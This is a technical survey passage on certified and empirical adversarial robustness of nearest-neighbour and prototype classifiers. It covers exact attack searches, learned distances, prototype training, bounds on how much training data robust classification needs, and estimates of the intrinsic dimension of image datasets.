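*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2021) proposed GeoAdEx, a search that visits the cells in order of distance from the input x. It starts in the cell that contains x, lists that cell's walls with their distances from x, and crosses the nearest one. If the cell on the other side has a different label, the search ends, and the distance to that wall is the robustness radius. Otherwise, the search adds the new cell's walls to the list and crosses the nearest wall that leads to an unvisited cell.

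The search is exact because a straight line from x to the closest differently labelled input crosses only walls that are no further from x than that input. The search therefore reaches that input's cell before it crosses any more distant wall. Two neighbouring cells differ in exactly one of their k points, so a cell has at most k(n − k) walls. For each possible wall, a small quadratic program determines whether it exists and, if so, how far away it is.

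A user can stop the search early and still have a certificate. Every location closer to the input than the last wall taken from the list has the predicted label, so the distance to that wall is a lower bound on the radius. The distance to the nearest wall found so far with a differently labelled cell behind it is an upper bound.

Both guarantees require a complete list of each cell's neighbours, which takes too long to compute for large datasets in high dimensions. For k above 1, Sitawarin and colleagues therefore considered only a fixed number of training points close to each of the cell's k points. Because this can miss neighbouring cells, the search still finds valid attacks but can no longer establish that an attack is the shortest, and stopping early no longer gives a certificate. Their published results for k = 3, 5 and 7 are thus upper bounds on the radius.

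The strongest earlier attack was Sitawarin and Wagner's gradient-based one. They replaced the vote with a smoother penalty, which falls as the input moves towards selected points of another class and away from selected points of its own. On 2,000 MNIST images of the digits 3 and 5, the attack took about five minutes at each k. At k = 1, the changes it found had a mean length of 2.748, 11 per cent above the exact minimum of 2.475. At k = 5, the mean was 3.091, compared with 3.247 for the approximate method from *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, which took 44 hours.

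GeoAdEx found shorter changes than the earlier attacks on all seven datasets at k = 3 and k = 5, and on four of the seven at k = 7. Its changes were on average 11, 8 and 4 per cent shorter than those of the best earlier attack at k = 3, 5 and 7. GeoAdEx sometimes took ten times as long as the second-best attack. On two of the three datasets tested at different time limits, an earlier attack did better when the limit was about a second per input.

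The differences were largest where classes overlapped. On synthetic data of this kind, with k = 7, GeoAdEx found a mean perturbation length of 0.043 and the gradient-based attack 0.046, while the approximate method from *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* found 0.220. The last figure is at least five times the true mean radius.

### Learning a distance with larger certificates

Changing the classifier can enlarge the true radius, but better computation cannot. Euclidean distance gives every coordinate the same weight, even those unrelated to the label. A Mahalanobis distance applies a linear map G to the data and then measures Euclidean distance. With M = GᵀG, the squared distance between x and v is D(x, v) = (x − v)ᵀM(x − v).

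Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, choose G to make certificates large. The attacker's change is still measured by its Euclidean length in the original coordinates, and the points equally far from u and v still form a hyperplane. The distance from x to it is

H(u, v) = (D(x, v) − D(x, u)) / (2‖M(v − u)‖),

or zero if that is negative. Putting this into the formula for general k gives a certificate for the learned distance. Multiplying M by a constant changes the numerator and denominator equally, so training cannot enlarge the certificate merely by stretching the scale.

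For example, suppose only the first coordinate matters for the label. The input is (0, 0), with one same-class point at (0, 3) and one other-class point at (4, 0). With Euclidean distance, the radius is (16 − 9)/(2 × 5) = 0.7. A distance that ignores the second coordinate raises the radius to 16/(2 × 4) = 2.

Training minimises the average of ℓ(certificate at x) over all training points x, where ℓ is a loss that falls as the certificate grows. The certificate at x leaves out x itself, which would otherwise be its own nearest neighbour. Computing the full formula at every step would take too long, so the algorithm draws one same-class point and one other-class point from the ten nearest of each kind, and adjusts G to increase H(u, v) for that pair. This only approximates the objective, but it does not weaken the final certificates, which come from the full formula.

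The table compares certified robust accuracy, in per cent, for Euclidean and learned distances on 1,000 test examples per dataset. The figures for k = 1 are exact, and those for k = 11 are lower bounds.

| Dataset | n | d | Euclidean radius | k = 1, Euclidean | k = 1, learned | k = 11, Euclidean | k = 11, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 1.0 | 72.6 | 77.8 | 64.0 | 72.4 |
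| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 1.0 | 39.4 | 43.2 | 35.0 | 41.1 |
| USPS | 7,291 | 256 | 1.0 | 41.5 | 43.5 | 41.4 | 47.3 |
| Splice | 1,000 | 60 | 0.2 | 32.3 | 63.0 | 17.4 | 65.5 |
| Satimage | 4,435 | 36 | 0.15 | 35.8 | 39.5 | 42.1 | 46.0 |
| Pendigits | 7,494 | 16 | 0.2 | 65.3 | 65.6 | 68.4 | 69.2 |

The learned distance did better in every comparison, but the gain varied widely. On Splice it nearly doubled the certified share at k = 1, partly because Euclidean distance had an ordinary accuracy of only 68.0 per cent there, against 87.0 for the learned distance. On Pendigits, the gain at k = 1 was three test examples out of 1,000.

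The last columns also show that voting made the Satimage classifier more robust. With either distance, more examples were certified at k = 11 than were robust in total at k = 1, and the certificate may miss part of the benefit. The lower figure for MNIST at k = 11 does not show that voting reduced robustness there. With Euclidean distance, 64.0 per cent of the test images had a certificate of at least 1.0 and an attack left 89.6 per cent correctly classified, so the true share of robust images lies somewhere between.

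Learning a distance for accuracy alone can make a classifier much less robust. Large margin nearest neighbour, a standard method that separates classes by a margin under the learned distance, had almost the same ordinary accuracy on MNIST as Euclidean distance at k = 1. But at a radius of 1.0, its exact robust share was 0.1 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for Euclidean distance. This is probably because it gives a large weight to directions in which the data vary little, so a small change to the input can alter the distances greatly.

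### Replacing the training set with prototypes

A nearest-prototype classifier stores a limited number of labelled points, called prototypes, and gives an input the label of the closest one. It is a one-neighbour rule with different stored points, so the certificates and exact methods for k = 1 apply unchanged. Voráček and Hein choose the positions of the prototypes to maximise

average over training points x of min( certificate at x, R ),

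where the certificate is the midway-hyperplane bound and R is a cap. Without the cap, training could give a few points very large certificates while many others kept small ones. For a misclassified training point, the objective uses a negative distance, based on how far the point lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so that these points also pull the prototypes towards better positions.

On MNIST, 4,000 prototypes reached an ordinary accuracy of 97.3 per cent, slightly above that of one nearest neighbour with all 60,000 training images. The difference in robustness was much larger. At a Euclidean radius of 1.5, certified robust accuracy was 75.5 per cent, compared with 52.1, and at a radius of 2 it was 56.1 per cent, compared with 23.7. For changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel, it was 85.8 per cent, compared with 78.3. (That last figure is higher than the 72.94 per cent in the 2019 experiments,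 probably because Voráček and Hein allow only valid pixel values.)

Part of the improvement over earlier prototype classifiers comes from better certification. In 2020, Saralajew and colleagues trained prototypes and used the triangle bound to certify 34.4 per cent of MNIST images at a radius of 1.58. Voráček and Hein computed the exact radii for the same kind of classifier and found that 67.1 per cent were robust. Their own prototypes reached 73.0 per cent.

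Prototypes helped less on CIFAR-10. With 800 prototypes per class, ordinary accuracy was 49.2 per cent and certified robust accuracy at a radius of 0.25 was 36.4 per cent, compared with 35.7 and 25.7 per cent for one nearest neighbour. Measuring distance between the features of a fixed neural network raised ordinary accuracy to 80.3 per cent, but those certificates cover bounded changes in the features, not in the pixels.

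Learned prototypes are no longer random draws from the data distribution. Their certificates are still valid, but a sample guarantee that assumes randomly drawn training points does not apply to them.

### Which method to use

| Classifier | Data size | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | up to at least n = 60,000 and d = 784 | quadratic programs with screening | exact radius |
| k = 1 | n too large for the programs | hyperplane bound, using only the nearest same-class point | certificate, in about n × d steps |
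| k = 3 or more | small n and d | outward search with complete neighbour lists | exact radius, or a certificate if stopped early |
| k = 3 or more | n in the tens of thousands, any d | general-k formula with all pairs | certificate, in about n² × d steps |
| k = 3 or more | larger n | general-k formula with at least q same-class points | certificate, possibly smaller |

The first two rows also apply to prototypes, with n as the number of prototypes. Computing the exact radius for the MNIST prototypes took about half a second per image. For k = 3 or more, an attack is worth running alongside the certificate, because a wide gap between the two radii means the certificate may greatly understate the true radius. If the certified radii are too small and retraining is possible, prototypes are the natural choice when storage or speed matters. Learning a distance instead keeps the original training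 points and allows larger k.

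## How many training points the guarantee needs when the classes are apart

Suppose that any two possible inputs with different labels are at least s apart. A one-neighbour classifier then correctly labels any test input whose covering distance a (the distance to its nearest training point) is less than s, with a robustness radius of at least (s − a)/2. Adding training data reduces a, so the guaranteed radius rises towards s/2. The amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the dimension d, and only stronger assumptions about the classes reduce it.

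### From covering distance to radius

The relation follows from the triangle bound (m − h)/2. Every training point of another class lies at least s from the input x. If a is below s, the nearest training point therefore belongs to x's own class, so the prediction is right, h equals a, and m is at least s. This gives

radius ≥ (s − a)/2.

The relation holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, provided s, the classifier and the attacker all use the same one. To guarantee a radius of r, the training data must make a at most s − 2r. If a is s or more, the bound is zero or negative, so it gives no information, and the prediction itself may be wrong.

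The radius (s − a)/2 is the largest that can be proved from s and a alone. If the input is at 0 on a line, with a same-class training point at −a and an other-class training point at s, the boundary lies midway between the two training points, exactly (s − a)/2 from the input. The ceiling of s/2 applies to every classifier, not just nearest neighbours. If two inputs with different labels are s apart and a classifier labels both correctly, their radii add up to at most s, so at least one is s/2 or less.

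Data help here only because the classes are apart. If they overlapped, other-class training points could keep arriving closer to x. Adding a training point of x's own class never lowers the radius at a correctly classified x, because it can only enlarge the region with that label. Other-class points can only shrink that region, so they never raise the radius and may lower it as data accumulate. For example, let one class fill the interval from 0 to 1 and the other the interval from 1.4 to 2.4, so that s is 0.4. With training points at 0.8 and 2.2, the boundary is at 1.5 and an input at 0.9 has a radius of 0.6. A new other-class point at 1.4 cuts the radius to 0.2, and a new same-class point at 1.0 then raises it to 0.3. The guarantee is (0.4 − 0.1)/2 = 0.15 at all three stages.

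The training points have to lie close to the inputs that actually occur, but not to every altered input that an attacker could produce. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) shows that, when the data lie on a surface of much lower dimension than the input space, a nearest-neighbour classifier needs far fewer training points than a learner that is correct only within a fixed distance of each one. That learner needs enough points for the balls of that radius around them to cover the whole region around the surface that the attacker can reach. The nearest-neighbour classifier needs fewer because its Voronoi cells extend outwards from the surface and include the altered inputs.

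When k neighbours vote, a majority is q = (k + 1)/2 votes, and the same argument works if we replace a with the distance from x to the q-th nearest training point in x's class. That distance is at least a, so on separated classes the guarantee needs more data as k grows.

Two theorems cover the limit of infinite training data, but neither gives a value of n that is large enough. Hagai and Weiss conclude that a one-neighbour classifier becomes robust at radius s/2 on all test inputs as n goes to infinity, because a goes to zero. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that if the classes are more than 2r apart, astuteness at any radius below r approaches 1, for k = 1 and for any k that grows more slowly than n.

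### Counting boxes

Prach and Lampert give such a value in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. Their theorem assumes that every coordinate of the data lies between 0 and 1, and that maximum-coordinate distance is used for s, the classifier and the attacker. They state it for r = s/4 but note that the proof adapts to other radii. The proof for any r below s/2 is as follows.

1. Cut each axis into D equal intervals, where D is 1/(s − 2r) rounded up to a whole number. This divides the unit cube into D^d boxes, and two points in the same box differ by at most s − 2r in any coordinate.
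2. Suppose a test input falls in a box that contains a training point. That training point is closer than s, so it has the same label as the input. The covering distance is therefore at most s − 2r and the radius is at least r.
3. The guarantee can fail only if the test input falls in an empty box. For a box with probability p, the chance that the test input falls in it and all n training points miss it is p(1 − p)ⁿ. This is at most p·exp(−np), which is never more than 1/(en), where e is 2.718.
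4. Adding up over all boxes gives an average failure share of at most D^d/(en). This is 1 per cent or less if n is at least 36.8 × D^d.

The number of training points that suffices for radius r on 99 per cent of inputs, on average, is therefore

n = 37 × ⌈1/(s − 2r)⌉^d,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up, which happens before taking the power. The table gives the result for s = 0.4.

| Radius r | Intervals per axis | d = 2 | d = 7 | d = 784 |
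|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct label only) | 3 | 333 | 80,919 | about 10³⁷⁶ |
| 0.10 | 5 | 925 | 2.9 million | about 10⁵⁵⁰ |
| 0.15 | 10 | 3,700 | 370 million | about 10⁷⁸⁶ |
| 0.19 | 50 | 92,500 | 2.9 × 10¹³ | about 10¹³³⁴ |

Raising r from 0.10 to 0.15 halves the covering distance that the guarantee allows, from 0.2 to 0.1, which multiplies the number of training points needed by 2^d. That is a factor of 4 in two dimensions, 128 in seven and about 10²³⁶ in 784. As r approaches s/2 = 0.2, the number needed goes to infinity in any dimension, so a user who can accept a radius well below s/2 needs far less data.

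A dataset the size of MNIST, with 60,000 points, is enough for r = 0.10 only up to d = 4. Collecting more data helps little in high dimensions, because the box width that n points can support shrinks like n^(−1/d). Doubling the data reduces this width by 29 per cent for d = 2, by 9 per cent for d = 7 and by 0.09 per cent for d = 784.

The 99 per cent is an average over training sets as well as test inputs, so some training sets can do worse. By Markov's inequality, at most one training set in ten leaves more than 10 per cent of inputs without the guarantee. To have a 95 per cent chance that at most 1 per cent of inputs lack the guarantee, a user can reduce the average share that lack it to 0.05 per cent, which takes 20 times as many training points.

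### How much of the count is necessary

The factor of 37 allows for the worst-case distribution, in which one box holds most of the probability and each of the others has a probability of about 1/n, so many of them stay empty. If the data were spread evenly over the boxes, 4.6 training points per box would be enough. For d = 2 and r = 0.10, this would reduce the count from 925 to 115.

Even with more careful counting, the number of training points needed would still grow exponentially with the dimension d. With r = 0.10, each training point covers the inputs within 0.2 of it in every coordinate, which form a cube with sides of 0.4 and a volume of 0.4^d. If the data fill the unit cube evenly, covering 99 per cent of them takes at least 0.99 × 2.5^d training points, which is 604 for d = 7 and about 10³¹² for d = 784. The base could therefore fall from 5 to 2.5 at best. Lecture notes from KTH,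 a technical university in Stockholm, call the general problem the curse of dimensionality: volume grows so fast with dimension that the available data become sparse, and the amount needed for a reliable result often grows exponentially.

Images do not fill the cube. With 60,000 training images, far fewer than the 10³⁷⁶ in the first row of the table, a one-neighbour rule using Euclidean distance classifies about 97 per cent of MNIST test images correctly. For CIFAR-10, with the gap of 0.212 that Yang and colleagues measured and changes of up to 0.031, the formula gives 7 intervals on each of 3,072 axes, or about 10²⁵⁹⁸ training points. That many points would be enough for every distribution with that gap, so the number is not evidence that the classifier will fail on images. But it is too large for d and s alone to support a guarantee for them.

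Replacing D^d with the number of boxes in which data can occur can tighten the bound, because only those boxes contribute to the sum in step 4. If the data lie near a surface of low intrinsic dimension d*, that number grows roughly like D^(d*).

### Why the Euclidean count is worse

In Euclidean distance, two points in the same box can be further apart than the box is wide, because the diagonal is √d times the side. To keep the covering distance at s − 2r, the boxes must be narrower by a factor of √d, and the count becomes

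n = 37 × ⌈√d/(s − 2r)⌉^d.

For s = 0.4 and r = 0.10, the guarantee needs 2,368 training points when d = 2, about 3.9 billion when d = 7 and about 10¹⁶⁸⁴ when d = 784. Prach and Lampert give the order of growth as c^d × d^(d/2) for some constant c.

The extra factor does not come from using boxes instead of better-fitting balls. A Euclidean ball of radius 0.2 in 784 dimensions has a volume of about 10⁻¹²⁰¹, so covering 99 per cent of evenly spread data takes more than 10¹²⁰¹ balls. The task is also harder when the same numbers are used for Euclidean distance, because a gap of 0.4 is tiny compared with the unit cube's diagonal of √784 = 28. If s and r both grow in proportion to √d, the factor cancels and the count is the same as for maximum-coordinate distance.

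The choice of distance also affects how large the gap must be. Suppose the classifier uses Euclidean distance and the attacker may change every coordinate by up to r. Hagai and Weiss show that a Euclidean gap of 2r√d is enough for robustness in the limit of infinite data. For r = 0.1 and d = 784, that gap is 5.6. With a smaller gap, the classifier may still be robust at that r, but this argument doesn't guarantee it, however many training points there are.

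### A problem that defeats every learner

A more sophisticated learner might need less data than a nearest-neighbour rule, but no learner can avoid the requirement in Prach and Lampert's family of problems, mentioned earlier. For n training points, they set the dimension d to ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7, which is 23 when n = 50,000.

The first 22 features are each +1 or −1, chosen by independent coin flips, so together they give one of the 2²² = 4,194,304 corners of a hypercube. Each corner has a fixed label, also +1 or −1, and the family contains one problem for each way of labelling the corners. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

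Ordinary accuracy is easy to achieve because a linear rule that predicts the sign of the last feature is right on every input in every problem of the family. Each problem also has a robust classifier, which rounds each of the first 22 features to +1 or −1 and looks up the label of that corner. No change shorter than 1 can alter its answer.

That classifier is hard to learn from the training data. An attacker can set the last feature to zero with a change of length δ, which leaves only the corner to indicate the label. The training data include at most 50,000 of the 4.2 million corners, or 1.2 per cent. Averaged over the family, the label at any other corner is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so every learner is right half the time there. Even a learner that is perfect on the corners it has seen reaches an average robust accuracy of at most 50.6 per cent. For other values of n, the same calculation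 always gives less than 51 per cent.

The theorem shows that for each learner there is at least one problem in the family on which its expected robust accuracy is below 51 per cent. It does not rule out success on a particular problem, because the average runs over all labellings and some of them are easy. For example, if every corner had the same label, a learner that always predicted the most common training label would succeed.

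The (s − a)/2 relation explains why a one-neighbour rule fails here. Neighbouring corners are 2 apart and may have different labels, so s is about 2 for nearly all labellings. At an unseen corner, the nearest training point is also at least 2 away, so the bound guarantees nothing. The training set therefore has to include almost every corner, and covering 99 per cent of them takes about 19 million training points. No other learner can infer the label of an unseen corner either, so any learner would need exponentially many training points for this problem.

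In real data, as in this construction, directions with little variance can still distinguish the classes. Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The components after the first 512 account for about 2 per cent of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on them alone reached 85 per cent test accuracy. When they combined these low-variance components with the first 16, an ordinary network reached 86 per cent. A network built for certified robustness reached only 35 per cent certified robust accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, compared with 62 per cent when all components were included.

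CIFAR-10 therefore contains small features that help accuracy but not robustness, much like the last feature in the construction. It clearly lacks the construction's large features, whose relation to the label follows no pattern. If it had them, no network could reach 62 per cent with ten classes and 50,000 images.

### Gaussian classes

If the classes have a simple shape, robustness can require far less training data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes, labelled +1 and −1, centred on the vectors θ and −θ. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. Each example is its class centre plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, where σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

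One training example is enough for 99 per cent ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get a vector w, then classifies a new input by the sign of the sum of its coordinates weighted by w. θ contributes about d to this sum, while the noise in different coordinates largely cancels.

An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to r can reduce the classifier's weighted sum by r times the total of the absolute weights. After one training example, the weights consist mostly of noise of size σ, so the attacker can reduce the sum by roughly rσd. This exceeds the signal, d, unless r is below about 1/σ, which is about d^(−1/4) because σ² is of order √d. Averaging over n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. The classifier becomes robust once rσ/√n is small, which requires n to be of order r²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples are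 enough for 99 per cent robust accuracy, for r up to 1/4.

They also prove that no learner can do much better. When θ is random, a learner with at most a constant times r²√d/log d examples has an expected robust error of nearly one half. With so few examples, every coordinate of the best possible estimate of θ is probably smaller than r. The attacker can therefore make the two classes indistinguishable to the learner by subtracting the whole estimate from inputs of one class and adding it to inputs of the other.

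The number of training points required grows with √d, where d is the dimension, rather than exponentially. From d = 7 to d = 784, √d grows by a factor of about 11, while 5^d grows by a factor of about 10⁵⁴³. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it can't be used to calculate how many training points either dimension needs.

The linear learner gains this advantage by averaging over all its examples, which a one-neighbour rule cannot do. Gaussian classes have no gap, so s is zero. The covering distance is also large. With d = 784 and σ = 2.6, two examples of the same class are typically about 100 apart, although the class centres are only 56 apart. The (s − a)/2 relation therefore gives no guarantee for such data, even if a learner designed for Gaussian data can classify them easily.

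In a second model, the number of examples needed for robustness depends heavily on the form of the classifier. Each class is centred on a corner of a hypercube, and each coordinate of an example matches that corner slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, but a robust linear classifier needs at least on the order of r²d/log d examples. If the classifier first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1, it undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too.

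Prach and Lampert's robust classifier uses the same rounding step, but learning it takes exponentially many examples because more remains to be learned after rounding. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, the labels depend on one corner, so a learner has to find only d bits. When the labels are arbitrary, it has to find 2^(d−1) separate bits.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained neural networks on image datasets of different sizes and tested them with attacks. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than accuracy under attack. Adding a rounding layer reduced the data needed on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. These results support the idea that the amount of data needed depends on the kind of data as well as the dimension, but because they come from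 attack tests, they do not establish how much data a certificate needs.

### Classes that a hyperplane separates

Gaussian classes overlap slightly, so some of the extra training points might be needed because of the overlap. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) removes the overlap by assuming that some linear classifier labels every possible input correctly with a radius of at least r.

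Even when the classes are apart, a robust classifier in d dimensions can need about d times as many examples as an ordinary one to reach a given error. For every learner and every n, there is a distribution with separated classes on which the expected robust error is at least a constant times d/n. On the same distribution, the expected ordinary error of a standard maximum-margin classifier is at most a constant times 1/n.

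In the hard distributions, the classes are only just far enough apart for radius r. Only one hyperplane is then robust at that radius everywhere, and the learner needs examples close to the edges of the classes to locate it. The number of such examples needed grows with d. Ordinary accuracy is easier to achieve because many other hyperplanes separate the classes without being robust.

When the robust margin is positive, the bound does not depend on the dimension. The robust margin is the distance that remains between the separating hyperplane and the classes after each input is enlarged to a ball of radius r. Bhattacharjee and colleagues train a linear classifier one example at a time. For each example, the algorithm finds the worst change of size r and, if the altered example is misclassified, adds it to the weights with the sign of its label. With n training examples, the expected robust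 error is at most a constant times ρ²/n, where ρ is the diameter of the enlarged data divided by the robust margin.

This bound is independent of d only if ρ is too. Data in the unit cube can have a diameter as large as √d. With d = 784 and a robust margin of 0.1, ρ² can therefore reach (28/0.1)² = 78,400 or slightly more. A robust error of 1 per cent would then take about 8 million examples times an unknown constant, which is still far fewer than 10⁵⁵⁰.

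A larger radius also raises the linear classifier's data requirement much less than it raises the box count's. If the hyperplane runs midway through a Euclidean gap of width s, the robust margin is (s − 2r)/2, so both bounds depend on s − 2r. With s = 0.4, raising r from 0.10 to 0.15 halves the margin, which multiplies the linear classifier's requirement by about 4 and the box count's by 2^d.

### When robustness needs no extra data

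Two recent theorems give conditions under which robustness requires no extra training data. They use the VC dimension v of a family of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, v is d + 1. If the family contains a perfect classifier, ordinary learning needs on the order of v/ε examples to reach an error of ε.

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proves that if the family contains a classifier with no robust error, order v/ε examples are also enough for a robust error of ε, whatever changes the attacker can make. The best earlier bound could be exponential in v. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proves the same result and extends it to families in which every classifier has some robust error. For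 those families, order v/ε² examples are enough to bring the robust error within ε of the family's best.

Both methods train many classifiers on random parts of the data, minimizing each one's robust errors on its part, and then combine their predictions (by majority vote when the family contains a perfect robust classifier). A single classifier trained this way can fail even when v is 1, because an attacker may be able to fool it at almost every input. But a change that fools one classifier usually does not fool most of the others, so the majority vote stays correct. The drawback is computation, since Montasser shows that the number of classifiers may have to grow exponentially with v, however many examples there are.

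These theorems are consistent with the lower bounds above. Hanneke and Shaeiri point out that the extra data needed in the Gaussian model is specific to that distribution. In the worst case, ordinary learning needs on the order of v/ε training points. Gaussian classes are far easier than the worst case for ordinary accuracy, but less so for robustness. In Prach and Lampert's construction, the linear rule on the last feature belongs to a very small family, but that family contains no robust classifier. The family that contains a robust classifier for every labelling has a VC dimension of 2²², so v/ε is exponential in d.

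The same reasoning shows why the nearest-neighbour count is so high, since the count assumes only that the classes are s apart. With s = 0.4, each axis of the unit cube has room for three values, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, so the cube contains a grid of 3^d points that can be labelled in any way. On this grid, no learner can do better than guess at points it has not seen, even without an attacker. For d = 7, the grid has 2,187 points, and any learner needs about 8,600 examples to reach 99 per cent ordinary accuracy, averaged over all labellings. The box argument guarantees the same accuracy for a one-neighbour rule with 80,919 examples. A better learner could therefore reduce the number of examples here by at most a factor of about ten, unless it used more information about the labels than the size of the gap.

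## Estimating the dimension that sets the data requirement

The box count grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates d, which is why it gives about 10²⁵⁹⁸ training points for CIFAR-10. But real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. For example, a picture of a black bar on a 28 by 28 grid has 784 pixel values, but if the bar can only shift sideways and rotate, its shift and angle determine all of them. These pictures therefore lie on a curved two-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space. The training points only have to cover that surface, so the number needed depends on the surface's dimension.

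### How neighbour distances reveal the dimension

The intrinsic dimension d* is the exponent at which the probability of finding data near a point grows with distance. If a random data point falls within distance r of a test input with probability p, then for small r

p ≈ c × r^(d*),

where c is a constant. On a flat sheet, doubling r quadruples the area within reach, so d* is 2 whatever the dimension of the space around the sheet.

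The chance that all n training points lie further away than r is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−np). It equals one half when np is 0.69. Solving for r gives the median distance to the nearest training point:

r ≈ (0.69/(cn))^(1/d*).

The typical distance therefore shrinks as n^(−1/d*). Prach and Lampert derive this law in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, with limits of 0.5 and 1 in place of 0.69. A user can estimate d* from an existing training set as follows.

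1. Keep some test inputs aside and draw random subsets of the training data, for example 1/64 of it, 1/32, and so on up to the whole set.
2. For each subset, find the distance from every test input to the nearest training point of its own class, and take the median.
3. Plot the median against the size of the subset, with both axes logarithmic. If the law holds, the points lie on a straight line with slope −1/d*.
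4. To estimate the n at which the median falls to a target a, multiply the current n by (current median/a)^(d*).

For example, if cutting the data to 1/64 of its size lengthens the median distance by 16 per cent, d* is log 64/log 1.16, or 28. Measuring distances only to training points of the input's own class matters on data such as CIFAR-10, where the nearest training image has the wrong label for about 64 per cent of test images. A median equal to the target distance means that only half of the inputs are within it. If c and d* were the same everywhere, bringing 99 per cent within it would take 6.6 times as many training points.

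A second method needs only one training set. It takes an input's nearest neighbours, say 100, and the distance R to the furthest of them. The Hill estimator of the local intrinsic dimension is 1 divided by the average of log(R/distance) over those neighbours. It works because the neighbours' distances are closer to R when the dimension is higher, which makes the average smaller. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, used an estimator of this kind on 1,000 MNIST test images and found an average dimension of 12.87. At that dimension, halving the neighbour distance takes about 7,500 times as much data, or 450 million images instead of 60,000.

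### The CIFAR-10 extrapolation

Prach and Lampert estimate from subsets of CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 coordinates, that d* is about 28. At that value, doubling the data shortens the typical neighbour distance by only 2.4 per cent, and halving the distance takes 2²⁸ (about 268 million) times as much data. They conclude that a distance close to 1 would require at least 10³¹ images, which is out of reach in practice. Going from 50,000 to 10³¹ images divides the distance by 8.7, so their figure implies a typical distance of almost 9 at 50,000 images.

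A distance of 1 may still be too long. By the (s − a)/2 relation, a guarantee for changes of up to 36/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10, would require classes at least 1.28 apart at that distance. Shortening the distance to 0.5 would raise the number of images needed to about 3 × 10³⁹.

No existing dataset can confirm an extrapolation this long. With d* at 28, the distance changes by 16 per cent between 800 and 50,000 images, and the estimate extends that trend until the distance has fallen to about a ninth. This assumes d* stays the same at distances much shorter than those in the data. Pixel noise could break that assumption. If every coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, two photographs of the same scene are typically 0.01 × √6,144 = 0.78 apart. At that scale the noise fills all 3,072 dimensions, and more data would hardly reduce the distance further. The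 estimate can also be too high, because a tightly folded surface looks higher-dimensional from a distance than close up.

The law also assumes that c and d* are similar for all inputs, although unusual images have fewer close neighbours than typical ones. And it assumes that new images are independent draws from the same source, so slightly altered copies of existing images would help less.

The choice of axes matters too. Prach and Lampert plot the distance itself against the logarithm of n, and this plot also looks nearly straight over the available range. Extending that line from 50,000 images would give a distance of zero at about 7 × 10¹⁶ images, which is impossible for data that vary continuously.

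The next table keeps today's distance at 8.7 and varies only d*.

| Intrinsic dimension d* | Images for a distance of 1 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 3 × 10²³ |
| 24 | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 28 | 10³¹ |
| 32 | 6 × 10³⁴ |

Changing d* by one changes the required number of images by a factor of 8.7, so 10³¹ is only a rough estimate. The conclusion that nobody can collect enough images is much safer, since it would hold even if d* were off by eight.

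### Covering a surface

The law n^(−1/d*) describes how close training points come to inputs on the surface, but an attacker can move an input off it. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a one-neighbour classifier is right everywhere within distance r of the surface if every point of the surface has a training point of its class within s − 2r. The (s − a)/2 relation gives the same limit for the covering distance, so letting the attacker leave the surface does not increase the data requirement.

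Most of the room an attacker has to perturb a point still lies in the d − d* directions that leave the surface. Suppose the two classes fill parallel flat squares, two units apart. The Voronoi cells of densely placed training points reach from each square roughly to the midpoint between the classes. Balls around the training points fill much less of this space. If balls of radius 1 cover two-dimensional squares completely, they contain at most π/d of the volume within distance 1 of the squares, which is 0.6 per cent for d = 502.

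Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that nearest neighbours need far fewer samples than adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed copies of the training inputs. They model adversarial training as a learner that is guaranteed to be right only within s/2 of each training point. This learner needs a training point within s/2 − r of every point of the surface, half the distance that is enough for nearest neighbours. For flat surfaces, they prove that it needs at least 2^(d*/2) times as many training points as nearest neighbours, which is a factor of 16,384 when d* = 28.

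The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't establish the claim about adversarial training. A one-neighbour classifier has a radius of at least s/2 at every training point, so apart from ties it is itself a ball learner. The theorem therefore measures how little a guarantee inside the balls implies about the space outside them. A real network also labels points outside the balls, and the theorem allows those labels to be as bad as possible.

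Their experiment on two flat squares is weaker evidence than it appears, because the training points lay on a regular grid instead of being drawn at random. With 450 training points, a one-neighbour classifier was perfectly robust in every dimension they tried, while an adversarially trained network became easier to attack as d grew. Even with 6,498 points, the network did not match the one-neighbour classifier. But both squares had the same edges, so each grid point apparently had a partner directly opposite in the other class, which randomly drawn points would not have. With that arrangement, the nearest-neighbour boundary runs exactly midway between the squares, and a single pair of opposite points would have given the same perfect score.

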